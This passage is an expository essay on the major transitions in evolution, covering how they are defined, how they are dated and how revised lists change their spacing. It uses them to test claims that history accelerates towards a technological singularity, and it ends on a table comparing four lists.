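# The Spacing of the Major Transitions in Evolution

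## The question and the background it needs

The major transitions in evolution are a few events that changed how living things store information and pass it to their offspring. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry drew up the best-known list in 1995, with eight entries running from the first enclosed sets of replicating molecules to human societies with language. In an interview for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith illustrated the idea with sex, through which an organism gets its genetic information from two parents instead of from one, as in simple division.

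The two biologists wanted to explain why some lineages had become more complex, and Szathmáry (2015) still put the problem that way when he revised the list in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*. Because an event's date has no bearing on whether it qualifies, the list can also be used to ask whether events chosen by a rule come faster and faster, a question its makers did not set out to answer.

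The question comes from a broader claim about history. Some writers expect a technological singularity, a moment when technical change becomes so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Part of their evidence is a series of past events in which each interval is shorter than the one before by a roughly constant factor, so that the events converge on a particular date. Such a series is called a singularity sequence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the best-known one in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its milestones run from the origin of the Milky Way to the sequencing of the human genome.

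Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, fitted a curve to Kurzweil's milestones. On that curve, the typical gap between events shrinks in proportion to the time left before the singularity, the point in 2029 when the rate of events becomes infinite. Two billion years ago there was about one event per billion years, two thousand years ago about one per millennium, and around 1800 about one per century. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave a singularity date of 2027. Korotayev does not expect an explosion on either date and thinks the pace of change is more likely to start falling.

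The curve fits very well, but the milestones are a problem. Kurzweil took them from the physicist Theodore Modis, who openly describes how he made them in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). Modis pooled 302 events from fifteen timelines, looked for clusters, and turned each cluster into a milestone. He added the dates to one timeline himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and some of the rest came from a biology professor's class assignment. One milestone, dated to 430 million years ago, combines the Cambrian explosion (the rapid appearance of many animal body plans in the fossil record) with the first trees and the first reptiles.

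Random errors of this sort would mostly add noise. A bias towards recent events, which people remember better, would be more serious, and Modis concedes that it alone might account for the crowding. He mentions an acquaintance who wanted Facebook listed as the equal of the Internet. Suppose that important events had really happened at a steady rate, and that a compiler's chance of including one was inversely proportional to its age. The gaps on the list would then grow in proportion to age, which is the pattern Korotayev found.

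Korotayev points out that Modis and Panov had no source in common and that their lists differ a good deal, yet the two curves are almost identical. This is good evidence that neither man copied the other, but weaker evidence against the bias, since both were looking back from about the year 2000.

A rule helps because it requires an event to have some property other than being memorable. Modis and Panov both include the extinction of the dinosaurs, but Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's rule excludes it because it did not change how organisms pass on information. Someone still has to judge which events meet the rule, and eight events are a small sample. Szathmáry himself remarks that anyone can define a list arbitrarily, and that how its items belong together is what matters.

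### Copying, variation and inheritance

Natural selection has few requirements. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) quotes a textbook version by the zoologist Mark Ridley: entities must reproduce, offspring must tend to resemble their parents, individuals must vary, and the variants must differ in how many offspring they leave. If all individuals are alike, selection cannot favor some over others. If offspring do not resemble their parents, the descendants of a successful variant are no better off than the rest.

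The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" for "anything in the universe of which copies are made", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). Evolution needs a slightly stricter kind of replicator, whose variations pass into the copies. Dawkins thought that replicators do well if they last, multiply quickly and copy accurately. A gene lasts as a sequence rather than as a physical object, since it loses half its physical substance each time a cell divides. This is why biologists describe heredity as the transmission of information. Philosophers have not settled on a formal theory of what "information" means here, but for genes in practice it means the order of the units in a chain molecule.

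Some replicators can carry much more heritable variation than others. Zachar and Szathmáry (2010), in *A New Replicator*, compare the number of stable types a replicator can take with the number of individuals in the population. Heredity is limited when there are fewer possible types than individuals, and selection soon has no new types to act on. An example would be a self-sustaining set of chemical reactions that can settle into only a handful of states.

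Heredity is unlimited when the possible types vastly outnumber the individuals. DNA is a chain built from four kinds of unit, so a stretch 100 units long has 4<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>60</sup>) possible sequences, more than life on Earth could ever produce. In Szathmáry's account, new inheritance systems start out limited and become unlimited through further evolution. He applies this to both genes and language.

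A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects some feature of the organism, in most familiar cases by specifying a protein. A chromosome is a long DNA molecule that carries many genes. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023) explains how joining genes together affects selection. Linked genes replicate at the same time, so they have less opportunity to compete with one another, and genes that work well together end up in the same offspring.

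Prokaryotes are cells without a nucleus. They fall into two main groups, bacteria and archaea, which look similar under a microscope but differ deeply in their chemistry. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells keep their chromosomes inside a nucleus. They include animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled organisms, such as amoebae. Nearly all eukaryotic cells also contain mitochondria, small bodies that supply the cell with energy and descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Because the eukaryotic cell formed through a merger, its origin has no single obvious date.

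### Dating deep time

Geologists date rocks mainly by measuring the decay of radioactive elements, and they infer a fossil's age from the rock around it. They usually give dates in Ga and Ma (billions and millions of years ago) and durations in Gyr and Myr (billions and millions of years).

A fossil shows that a group already existed, so it sets a minimum age for that group. *On the origin of animals and placental mammals* (Álvarez-Carretero, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the true age is always greater. Two lineages separate genetically before their bodies differ enough to distinguish their fossils, and the surviving rocks are a patchy sample of past times and places.

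Palaeontologists can measure part of the gap. Sister groups are the same age because they began at the same split. If the oldest known fossils of one group date to 100 Ma and those of the other to 60 Ma, the second group must have existed for at least 40 Myr without leaving any known trace. Palaeontologists call this stretch a ghost lineage. Among the early branches of the placental mammals, a group with a rich and well-studied fossil record, ghost lineages add up to at least 720 Myr.

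The molecular clock can estimate when two lineages split, even if the split is older than their oldest known fossils. Emile Zuckerkandl and Linus Pauling proposed it in the early 1960s, after noticing that differences between the proteins of two species seemed to build up with time. Suppose fossils show that two lineages split at 100 Ma, and their genes now differ at 10% of positions. A pair that differs at 20% would have split at about 200 Ma, if the rate of change was the same and few positions changed twice.

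The rate of genetic change has often differed between lineages. Soares and Rito (2026), in *The Evolution of Molecular Clocks*, discuss causes including generation time, metabolic rate and the strength of selection, and conclude that no universal clock exists. Most studies of deep time now use a relaxed clock, a statistical model that allows different branches of the family tree to evolve at different rates. This is more realistic, but genetic differences give only the product of rate and time. A long branch could mean slow change over a long period or fast change over a short one, and researchers need dated fossils to tell which. The result is a range of possible dates, whose position depends partly on the age limits researchers set at the start.

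Animals show how much this can matter. Their oldest accepted fossils are about 565 million years old. The clock analysis that Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues prefer puts the last common ancestor of living animals at 745–658 Ma. Graham Budd and Richard Mann, who favour a closer reading of the fossils, had rerun an earlier analysis, changing only the ancestor's maximum allowed age, which they set at 580 Ma. They got 579 Ma, and concluded that the method returns whatever limit the researcher sets.

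Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues reply that an estimate pressed up against its limit is a sign of conflict between the limit and the genes. They compared how well each version accounted for the data, and the one with the 580 Ma limit had a probability of around 10<sup>−20</sup>. This is a strong answer to the claim that the genes are uninformative, but it does not settle the date at 745–658 Ma, because the test assumes that the other fossil calibrations and the models of rate variation are correct. A different model of how rates vary, which fitted less well, gave 826–695 Ma. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (2024) also used a clock and arrived at a later date, within the Ediacaran Period, which began at about 635 Ma.

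### When does a transition happen?

Even if every date were exact, we would still have to choose which point in a group's history to date. Biologists divide the history of any living group into a stem and a crown. The crown is the last common ancestor of the living members and all of that ancestor's descendants. The stem is the extinct line that leads to the crown, with its side branches. The bird crown, for example, begins with the most recent common ancestor of sparrows and ostriches. *Tyrannosaurus* is on the bird stem because it is more closely related to birds than to crocodiles but does not descend from that ancestor.

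Chance alone can leave a long gap between the two starting points, so a long stem needs no special explanation. Beavan, Pisani and Donoghue (2021), in *Diversification dynamics of total-, stem-, and crown-groups*, simulated groups that split from their nearest living relatives at 500 Ma and then gained and lost species at constant rates. When the group ended with 10,000 living species, the crown began between 498 and 357 Ma in 95% of runs. With 1,000 species, the range was 495 to 234 Ma.

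Eukaryotes are an extreme case. *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (Kay, Spang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the archaeal lineage that became the host cell split from its nearest known relatives at 3.05–2.79 Ga. It dates the same split for the bacterial lineage that became the mitochondrion to 2.37–2.13 Ga, and the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes (LECA) to 1.80–1.67 Ga. These dates make the host's stem about 1.1 Gyr long and the mitochondrion's about 0.6 Gyr. Other clock studies disagree even about the age of LECA, and the published estimates collected in *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* (2025) range from 2.39 to 0.95 Ga.

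These dates bracket the transition. The host lineage was still an archaeon when it split, and it may have stayed an ordinary one for a long time, so the split is only the earliest possible start. Finding a closer living relative would also move the date of the split later. LECA already had a nucleus and mitochondria, so its age is the latest the transition could have been completed. To learn what happened between these dates, Kay and colleagues dated gene duplications along the two stems and concluded that the partnership between host and bacterium was probably under way by about 2.2 Ga.

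Ecological spread is separate from the completion of a transition. The first products of a completed transition can stay rare for a very long time, and they need not displace anything when they become common. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* (2016) notes that simpler organisms go on living beside the more complex ones. Some innovations hardly spread at all. Ciliates, a group of single-celled eukaryotes, keep one nucleus for reproduction and another for running the cell day to day, much as animals separate eggs and sperm from the rest of the body. Szathmáry calls this a limited transition because no vast radiation of new forms followed.

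Whether transitions are dated by their start, completion or spread can reverse the apparent trend. If life began at 4 Ga and animals at 0.69 Ga, the origin of the eukaryotic cell divides the time between them into two intervals. Dating the cell by the split of the host lineage, at about 2.9 Ga, gives intervals of 1.1 and then 2.2 Gyr, which suggests slowing. Dating it by LECA, at about 1.7 Ga, gives 2.3 and then 1.0 Gyr, which suggests acceleration. Any test of acceleration has to use the same kind of date for every event, or at least try each kind in turn.

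All the dates in this timeline are provisional. Those for insect societies and language are only rough orders of magnitude.

| Event | Provisional date | What the date marks |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | About 4 Ga | A round figure, also used by Modis |
| Chromosomes and the genetic code | After the first replicators, before the last common ancestor of living cells | An order of events, with no separate dates |
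| Eukaryotic cell, start | 3.05–2.79 Ga | Split of the host lineage, from Kay and colleagues |
| Eukaryotic cell, completion; sex | By 1.80–1.67 Ga | Age of LECA, from Kay and colleagues |
| Multicellular animals | 745–658 Ma | Crown age, from Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues; oldest fossils about 565 Ma |
| Insect societies with sterile workers | Roughly 150–100 Ma | Approximate origin in termites and ants |
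| Human language | Within about the last 2 Myr | Origin; proposals differ at least tenfold |

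## The information criterion and the eight transitions of 1995

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry counted an event as a major transition if it changed how living things store or pass on heritable information. They set out this rule, the information criterion, in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution* and in a short paper the same year.

In many of the transitions, units that had been able to reproduce alone also became able to reproduce only as parts of something larger, as happened to the bacteria that became mitochondria. In Web of Stories' *Examples of major transitions in evolution*, recorded in 1997, Richard Dawkins suggested to Maynard Smith that almost every transition except language had this property, and Maynard Smith agreed. Other biologists later made the property the basis of a rival rule, the individuality criterion, but in 1995 an event could count as a major transition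 without it.

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry wrote in 1995 that theory gives no reason to expect lineages to grow more complex with time, and that the evidence shows no general tendency for them to do so. Szathmáry later added that even a rising average might need no special explanation. Life presumably began close to the lowest complexity possible for a living thing. If lineages then gained and lost complexity at random, the average would rise, because they had little room to become simpler. The two men used the transitions to answer the narrower question of why eukaryotic cells are more complex than bacteria, and why animals and plants are more complex than single-celled organisms.

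### Limited and unlimited heredity

A chain of 100 bases (the units of DNA and of its close chemical relative RNA) has roughly 10<sup>60</sup> possible sequences, far more than unlimited heredity requires. A set containing one RNA molecule of each sequence would weigh about 40 million times as much as the Sun.

Nearly all of that capacity comes from the order of the units. Szathmáry, in *The evolution of replicators*, compares chains with a simpler and still hypothetical replicator, a small membrane bubble that grows, divides and passes on only its composition. The bubble's offspring inherit how many molecules of each kind it has, but not their arrangement. With *n* kinds of molecule and *k* molecules in all, a chain has *n<sup>k</sup>* possible types, while the bubble has at most

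(*n* + *k* − 1)! / ((*n* − 1)! *k*!)

For four kinds and 100 molecules, this comes to 176,851. A test tube could hold far more bubbles than that, so their heredity is limited. The real number of types would be lower still, since many compositions would not be stable.

Short chains can have limited heredity too. In 1986 the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski made a chain of six DNA bases that could copy itself without enzymes. Even if each position could hold any of the four bases, a chain of six would allow only 4,096 types. Much longer chains would not have worked, because a long strand stays stuck to its copy.

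Some limited systems survive inside modern cells. Rows of beating hairs cover the surface of a ciliate, and if part of a row is reversed, the cell's descendants inherit the reversal even though their genes have not changed. This happens because the old structure acts as a scaffold for the new one.

Szathmáry regards learning from others as one of the limited systems that became unlimited. Other animals pass on a small repertoire of habits, and early humans presumably did the same. Language removed the limit by combining a few dozen sounds into words and the words into sentences. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10<sup>40</sup> ten-word strings. Even if only one in a billion billion made sense, there would be 10<sup>22</sup> sentences.

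### The error threshold

A long message is no use if copying mistakes destroy it faster than selection can preserve it. The German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971. Suppose that a copying process gets each base right with probability *q*. A chain of *L* bases then comes out perfect with probability *q<sup>L</sup>*. Suppose also that the original sequence replicates *s* times as fast as its mutants, and that mutants never change back. The original persists only if *s* × *q<sup>L</sup>* is greater than 1. For a small error rate *u* = 1 − *q*, this means that

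*L* < ln(*s*) / *u*

With an error rate of 1% and an original that replicates 2.7 times as fast as its mutants, the limit is about 100 bases. Maynard Smith arrived at the same figure for copying without enzymes, according to *RNA World Modeling*. The limit rises only slowly with the original's fitness, reaching 230 bases if the original replicates ten times as fast as its mutants. Better copying helps much more, since cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a message ten times as long. As a rule of thumb, *On the origin of the translation system and the genetic code* gives a limit of about one error per genome per copy.

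This creates a problem for the origin of life. Accurate copying in modern cells depends on protein enzymes, and each amino acid takes three bases to specify. A gene of 100 bases could therefore specify only 33 amino acids, probably too few for an enzyme that copies genes. Longer genes would need more accurate copying, which would need longer genes. *Hypercycle* calls this Eigen's paradox.

The paradox is less severe if the first genes were RNA, because some RNA molecules, called ribozymes, act as enzymes themselves. What a ribozyme does depends more on how it folds than on its exact sequence. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* (Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry, 2014) treated a mutation as harmless if the molecule kept its fold. Only harmful mistakes count towards the limit, so if a third of single-base changes are harmless, a limit of 100 bases becomes 150.

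They tested the idea on short chains with a two-letter alphabet, for which they could calculate the fate of every possible sequence up to 16 units long. The share of harmless single changes predicted the error threshold well. They then applied the formula to 305 known ribozymes and other RNA molecules that bind particular targets. All could survive copying at 99% accuracy, and most at 96.5%. These results are somewhat optimistic because the calculation left out the positions in a ribozyme where only one particular base works.

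*A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller copier, QT45, a ribozyme of only 45 bases that can copy RNA. QT45 made its complementary strand, from which a new QT45 can be copied, with 94.1% accuracy per base. At that accuracy, only about one strand in 15 would be perfect. Even if we count just this round of copying, Eigen's formula requires QT45 to replicate more than 15 times as fast as its mutants, unless many of the mutations are harmless. Its yield was also only about 0.2% in 72 days. QT45 makes it more plausible that a copier could arise by chance, but it is still far from sustaining itself.

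### The list in order

Even if each short gene could stay under the threshold, an organism needs several, and separate genes compete. Eigen suggested that genes might have formed a ring, each helping the next to replicate. But a parasitic gene that receives help and gives none will replicate faster than the others. The first transition on the list, from free replicating molecules to molecules in compartments, offers a solution. A membrane enclosed a set of molecules that had previously carried their own information and replicated separately, and the set passed to the next generation as a group. In a model that Szathmáry helped to develop, the daughters of a dividing compartment receive slightly different mixtures of genes by chance. Compartments with too many parasites grow slowly, so those with a good mixture leave more descendants.

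The second transition joined separate genes into chromosomes. Separate genes can get lost when a cell divides. Suppose a primitive cell has five copies of each of ten essential genes, and each copy goes to one of the two daughter cells at random. A given daughter then has a 27% chance of missing at least one gene. If the ten genes are joined into one chromosome, and the cell has five copies of it, the chance falls to 3%. Joining genes made specialized enzymes worthwhile. While genes were separate, a cell did better with a few inefficient enzymes that could each do several jobs, because it had fewer kinds of gene to lose.

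The next transition was the change from RNA to DNA and protein. RNA had both stored information and acted as an enzyme. After the change, DNA stored the information, proteins did most of the chemical work, and a genetic code linked the two by matching each triplet of bases to an amino acid. A ribozyme has to be easy to copy as well as good at its job, but a protein does not need to be copied, because the cell copies its gene instead. Proteins could therefore take on a much wider range of tasks, including copying DNA accurately.

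Jablonka and Lamb (2006), in *The evolution of information in the major transitions*, think that the adoption of DNA and the origin of the genetic code were two events rather than one, and that either could have come first. The order of the early transitions is uncertain in other ways too. In the 1997 interview, Maynard Smith put the genetic code before cells and chromosomes, while Jablonka and Lamb suspect that genes began to link up when they were still made of RNA.

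The fourth transition, to eukaryotes, kept DNA and much the same genetic code but changed how cells organize and transmit their genes. Most of the DNA was now in a nucleus, on chromosomes that the cell could start copying at many points at once, and an elaborate form of cell division gave each daughter cell a full set. The mitochondria brought their own genes. The cell also had to pass on its internal membranes, because they grow only from existing membranes of the same kind and genes alone cannot rebuild them. According to Szathmáry, mitochondria supplied enough energy for a much larger genome, and the nucleus allowed more elaborate control of genes by separating copying a gene into RNA from making its protein. The difference was not immediate, however, and the largest bacterial genomes have about 10,000 genes, as many as some eukaryotes.

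Before the fifth transition, the origin of sex, an offspring got nearly all its genes from one parent. Afterwards, each gene in a parent had a 50% chance of reaching a particular offspring, and the rest of the offspring's genes came from a second parent. Useful mutations that arose in different individuals could now end up in one descendant, whereas a clonal lineage would have to acquire them one after another.

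The sixth transition produced animals, plants and fungi, whose bodies contain many kinds of cell. Almost all the cells in a body have the same genes, but a skin cell's daughters become skin cells because cells also pass on which genes are active, partly through chemical marks attached to the DNA. This is called epigenetic inheritance. Single cells already had simple versions of it, but large bodies needed more reliable ones, which Jablonka and Lamb think also helped to hold the body together. A specialized cell carries so many inherited marks that it can rarely produce a whole organism, which is one reason why mammals are difficult to clone. It therefore has little chance of competing with the egg and sperm cells.

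In the seventh transition, solitary animals gave rise to colonies in which some members never reproduce, such as those of ants and termites. Solitary insects pass on their genes through their own offspring, but sterile workers can do so only by helping relatives to breed. This arrangement allowed colonies to divide up the work, with some members specializing in breeding and others in gathering food or defending the nest.

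The last transition is from primate societies to human societies with language. Maynard Smith described the result as a dual inheritance system, in which people pass on information by words as well as by genes. Szathmáry points out that, unlike genes, the connections in a teacher's brain are not copied when the teacher explains Newton's second law. The student guesses what the law means and corrects those guesses until both can solve the same problems. Szathmáry thinks this makes cultural inheritance inexact, and is why culture evolves faster than genes.

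### Hard cases

To see how well the eight events fit the rule, Jablonka and Lamb recorded what each transition had changed. They treated DNA and the genetic code separately and included the nervous system, which they would add to the list.

| Transition | New type of heritable information? | New transmission between generations? | New form of storage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules in compartments | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
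| Chromosomes | No | Yes | Yes |
| DNA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Genetic code and proteins | No | No | Yes |
| Eukaryotes | No | Yes | No |
| Sex | No | Yes | Yes |
| Multicellular organisms | No | No | Yes |
| Nervous system | No | No | Yes |
| Colonies and social groups | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human language | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every event meets the criterion if a change in either storage or transmission is enough. Requiring both would exclude the genetic code, eukaryotes and multicellular organisms, which are hard to leave off any list of this kind. Szathmáry says nobody ever claimed that all the transitions had all the common features, or that each feature mattered equally in every case. That is fair, but it makes the criterion rather flexible. "Storage" refers to a new molecule for DNA, and to the specialized state of eggs and sperm for multicellular organisms.

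Sex illustrates the difficulty. It changes how information is transmitted, although it uses the same DNA and the same code as before and could be said only to shuffle existing information. A clone passes on its whole genome intact, whereas a sexual organism breaks up its genome in every generation and combines half of it with half of another. A better objection is that bacteria were already acquiring genes from one another, and Szathmáry doubts that they could have survived without doing so. Sex therefore made an existing process of gene mixing regular and thorough. It passes the test, though less clearly than DNA or language does, and Szathmáry removed it from his 2015 list for other reasons.

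Ant colonies are a weaker case. A queen and her mates pass on genes through eggs and sperm, as solitary insects do. Ants also exchange a good deal of information, for example by laying scent trails to food, but these trails soon fade and so don't count as inheritance. The three yeses in the table depend on social learning, which can keep a group's traditions going for generations. Jablonka and Lamb's evidence for this comes mainly from birds and mammals, and they say only that it may apply to insects. Most birds and mammals that learn from each other have no sterile castes, so a criterion based on social learning would cover a different set of societies from the one Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had in mind. Ant colonies seem to be included because a worker can no longer reproduce on her own. They should probably come off the list if the information criterion is applied strictly.

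The rule also excludes some important events. *Early evolution without a tree of life* sets the eight transitions beside the biochemist Nick Lane's ten great inventions of evolution, which include photosynthesis, sight and warm blood. Photosynthesis gave cells a new source of energy, but they passed on the genes for it in the same way as their other genes. Eyes collect information, but animals do not inherit what their parents saw. The move to land required new kinds of skin, limbs and eggs but did not change how they were inherited.

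The 1995 list excludes these events because it requires that inheritance itself change. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* distinguishes major transitions from merely important adaptations by whether they change what can evolve afterwards. On its own, this test is much looser, and it would not exclude eyes or the move to land. Eyes made new forms of hunting and camouflage possible, and most of the animals and plants we know best could not have evolved without the move to land.

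The nervous system is harder to exclude. Jablonka and Lamb consider its omission serious, including in their own earlier work, because the nervous system transmits a new kind of information and animals need it to learn from one another. But nerve signals travel within one body and are lost when it dies. Although most epigenetic marks in an animal's body are lost then too, a dividing cell passes them on to its daughters, whereas a nerve signal does not produce offspring that resemble it. The nervous system is therefore better seen as a precondition for later transitions than as a transition itself. Counting it would divide the interval between the first animals and the first insect colonies in two.

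## How the list changes when the criterion changes

Biologists have revised the 1995 list several times, mainly because critics doubt that a single criterion defines it. Most of the eight transitions joined independent units into a larger one, but a few only changed how existing units handled information. Biologists disagree about which feature matters more, and have merged, dropped and added entries accordingly. Each revision changes which dates can be used to test for acceleration.

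### Two books in one

Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, presents the main objection at length. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A scientific category is useful if what we learn about one member helps us to understand the others. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry hoped that their transitions would be similar enough for this.
2. Some of the transitions, such as the origins of animals and of ant colonies, turned units that had reproduced alone into parts of a larger unit.
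3. Others did not. A cell that acquires a genetic code is still one cell, and a group of primates that acquires language is still a group.
4. These events need different explanations. Cooperation and division of labor help to explain both animals and ant colonies, but an account of how the genetic code arose tells us little about language.
5. The list therefore combines two categories. It should become two lists, or lose the entries that do not fit.

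Maynard Smith and Szathmáry accepted that the genetic code did not fit the pattern of units joining together. One could instead group all eight events by the information criterion alone, as changes in how organisms store or transmit information, but Saberi thinks "information" is too vague for this. The order of bases in DNA and the meaning of a sentence are both information, but they differ greatly and evolved under different pressures.

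The biologist David Queller made a similar point in a 1997 review, describing the book as two books in one, "The Acquisition of Inheritance Characteristics" and "Cooperators since Life Began". Szathmáry accepts the description but considers it "a feature rather than a bug". Anything that evolves by natural selection has to multiply and pass on its variations. Some transitions changed what multiplies and others changed how inheritance works, so he would be surprised if a single dimension captured all the major events.

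The information criterion came later. La, Grochau‐Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity*, point out that Maynard Smith's first paper on the subject, from 1988, dealt only with how new levels of organization arise. This explains why the two ideas are only loosely connected, but not which one makes the better list.

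### Szathmáry's list of 2015

Szathmáry's revised list has seven entries: protocells (the first enclosed cells), the genetic code and protein synthesis, the eukaryotic cell, plastids, multicellularity, animal societies with sterile castes, and human societies with language. Plastids, the structures in which plants and algae carry out photosynthesis, descend from free-living bacteria, as mitochondria do. Szathmáry listed them separately because they joined an already well-established eukaryotic cell and some eukaryotic lineages seem never to have had them.

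Chromosomes and sex lost their separate places on the list. Szathmáry adopted the biologist Andrew Bourke's suggestion that each transition has three phases: a larger unit forms, something maintains it, and it then evolves further. Chromosomes kept the genes in a protocell from competing with one another, so Szathmáry treats them as a late phase in the origin of cells.

He treats sex as part of the origin of the eukaryotic cell, which he thinks could not have survived without it. He also argues that a mating pair is not a new individual, because it does not become a component of anything larger, as a cell does in a body, and it produces single offspring rather than more mating pairs. But he considers the decision provisional, since nobody yet has a detailed account of how eukaryotes arose.

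Szathmáry sees a less top-heavy list as one benefit of these mergers. The 1995 table listed the oldest events first, and five of its eight entries came before multicellular organisms. The mergers removed two of those five, but the addition of plastids means that early entries still make up four of seven. Szathmáry has biological reasons for both mergers, but he also counts a better balance between early and late entries as an advantage, which is a reason for a little caution when using his list to test the spacing of the transitions.

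Szathmáry also tries to show that each of the seven entries involves both a new kind of individual and a new way of handling information. For the genetic code, he imagines two lineages of early cells whose codes cover partly different sets of amino acids. If the lineages exchange genes, their proteins start to use both sets, including the proteins that run the code, so neither set can now work without the other. He concludes that two independent systems have become one. The code may well have grown this way, but only sets of molecules inside the cells merged, and the cells went on reproducing as before.

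His case for human societies is more cautious. He accepts that human groups are too short-lived to count as individuals as beehives do. But he argues that language allowed unrelated people to negotiate a division of labor, that groups compete through their cultures, and that grandmothers resemble a non-reproductive caste because they help raise their descendants after they can no longer have children. These similarities are real, but they don't make a society a unit that reproduces. Language is on the list mainly because it changed inheritance.

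### New individuals only

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) uses only the individuality criterion. *What are the major transitions?* (Herron, 2021) defines a transition as an evolutionary change that produces a new population of evolutionary individuals. An evolutionary individual is a member of a population on which natural selection can act.

La and colleagues describe how a group can become an individual in this sense. Its members first cooperate on something that none could do alone. Cheats then take the benefits without contributing, and the group survives only if it evolves ways to restrain them. Next, some members specialize in keeping the group alive and others in reproducing. Once neither can manage without the other, selection acts mainly on the group.

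In *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, Queller calls a transition fraternal if the members that form the group are alike, as cells in a body are, and egalitarian if they are unlike, as the partners in a eukaryotic cell were.

| | Fraternal | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Cells in a body, insects in a colony | Nucleus and mitochondria, genes in a chromosome |
| First advantage | Economies of scale | Division of labor |
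| Do some members give up reproduction? | Yes | No |
| What limits conflict | Kinship | Mutual dependence |

Unlike a worker ant, a mitochondrion cannot give up reproduction, because the nucleus does not carry a copy of the mitochondrial genome. Both partners must therefore keep reproducing, and the union lasts only if neither gains much at the other's expense.

Herron compares his proposal to astronomers' 2006 decision that Pluto was not a planet. They had found many similar objects and could not have kept Pluto without either counting the others as planets or bending the definition. Herron likewise removes the genetic code, sex and language from the list, and adds plastids, mutualisms (partnerships between species) and colonial animals. His list still has eight entries, but only five are from the original.

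He hopes that a larger, more uniform sample will reveal general principles, but many of his entries are types of event rather than single events. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) note in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that his criterion covers the societies of naked mole-rats and the colonies of the Portuguese man o' war, a floating relative of jellyfish. Neither has anything to do with human origins. A singularity sequence is supposed to lead to human technology, so a list built on a consistent biological rule may be a poor test of the singularity claim.

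Applying the criterion also requires judgment. Herron says that individuality comes in degrees and that any dividing line is arbitrary. The biologist Richard Michod, who did much to develop the individuality criterion, counted sex as a major transition in 2011, but Herron does not.

### Nervous systems and ecosystems

Jablonka and Lamb would add the nervous system to the list. They overlooked it at first because they were studying what passes between individuals, not between the cells of one animal. They came to think this was a poor reason to leave it out, since nerves carry signals faster and more precisely than hormones and let an animal store memories.

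Jablonka and Lamb compare the nervous system with the genetic code. Both introduced a new way of encoding and interpreting information without combining smaller units into a larger one. If the code belongs on the list, it seems inconsistent to leave out the nervous system. The objection that offspring do not inherit nerve signals holds only if the criterion is limited to storing information and transmitting it between generations. Jablonka and Lamb's criterion also includes how organisms process information, and the nervous system clearly meets it.

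Szathmáry leaves the matter open. He suggests a separate category of "filial" transitions, in which a new evolving system, such as the nervous system or the vertebrate immune system, appears inside an existing individual. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* applies the idea of a transition to cognition. Saberi would list changes of this kind separately, under their own criterion.

Robin, Denton and colleagues (2021) object in *Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information* that all these lists leave out what happened to the rest of the living world. They keep the old categories, renamed "Fusions" and "Information Leaps", and unlike Szathmáry they still count sex as a transition. They also add a category for bodily innovations that gave a large competitive advantage, such as flight, which lets them include events like the move to land that the 1995 rule excluded.

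Robin and colleagues ask separately whether an event irreversibly transformed ecosystems. The first cells meet this criterion because they created the first ecosystem. The eukaryotic cell does not meet it on its own, since eukaryotes appeared by about 1.6 Ga but remained a minor part of a bacterial world for roughly a billion years. Robin and colleagues class the eukaryotic cell as a facilitating step, necessary but not sufficient for the later spread of large animals in the Ediacaran and Cambrian. Sex, multicellularity and rising oxygen also contributed to that spread.

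Their scheme has five levels of information. The first three are genes, epigenetic marks and learning. The fourth is information stored outside the body, from scent trails to writing. They think it has arguably allowed humans to transform ecosystems too. The fifth is "dark" information, which computer algorithms produce by processes that people may not be able to follow.

Ecological effects are worth studying, but they are a weaker basis for testing acceleration. The scheme dates eukaryotes by when they spread, long after they originated. It also has some of the same problem as Modis's milestones, because someone has to decide how large an effect must be to count. Robin and colleagues admit that their category of competitive innovations is subjective.

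### What the changes do to the spacing

The table compares the four lists that have definite entries.

| Event | 1995 list | Jablonka and Lamb | Szathmáry (2015) | Herron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocells | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chromosomes | Yes | Yes | Part of protocells | Yes |
| DNA and the genetic code | One entry | Two entries | One entry, for the code | No |
| Eukaryotic cell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
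| Sex | Yes | Yes | Part of the eukaryotic cell | No |
| Plastids | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Multicellularity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nervous system | No | Yes | No | No |
| Societies with sterile castes | Yes | Yes, with other social groups | Yes | Yes |
| Human language | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mutualisms | No | No | Only as limited transitions | Yes |
| Colonial animals | No | No | No | Yes |
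| Number of entries | 8 | 10 | 7 | 8 |

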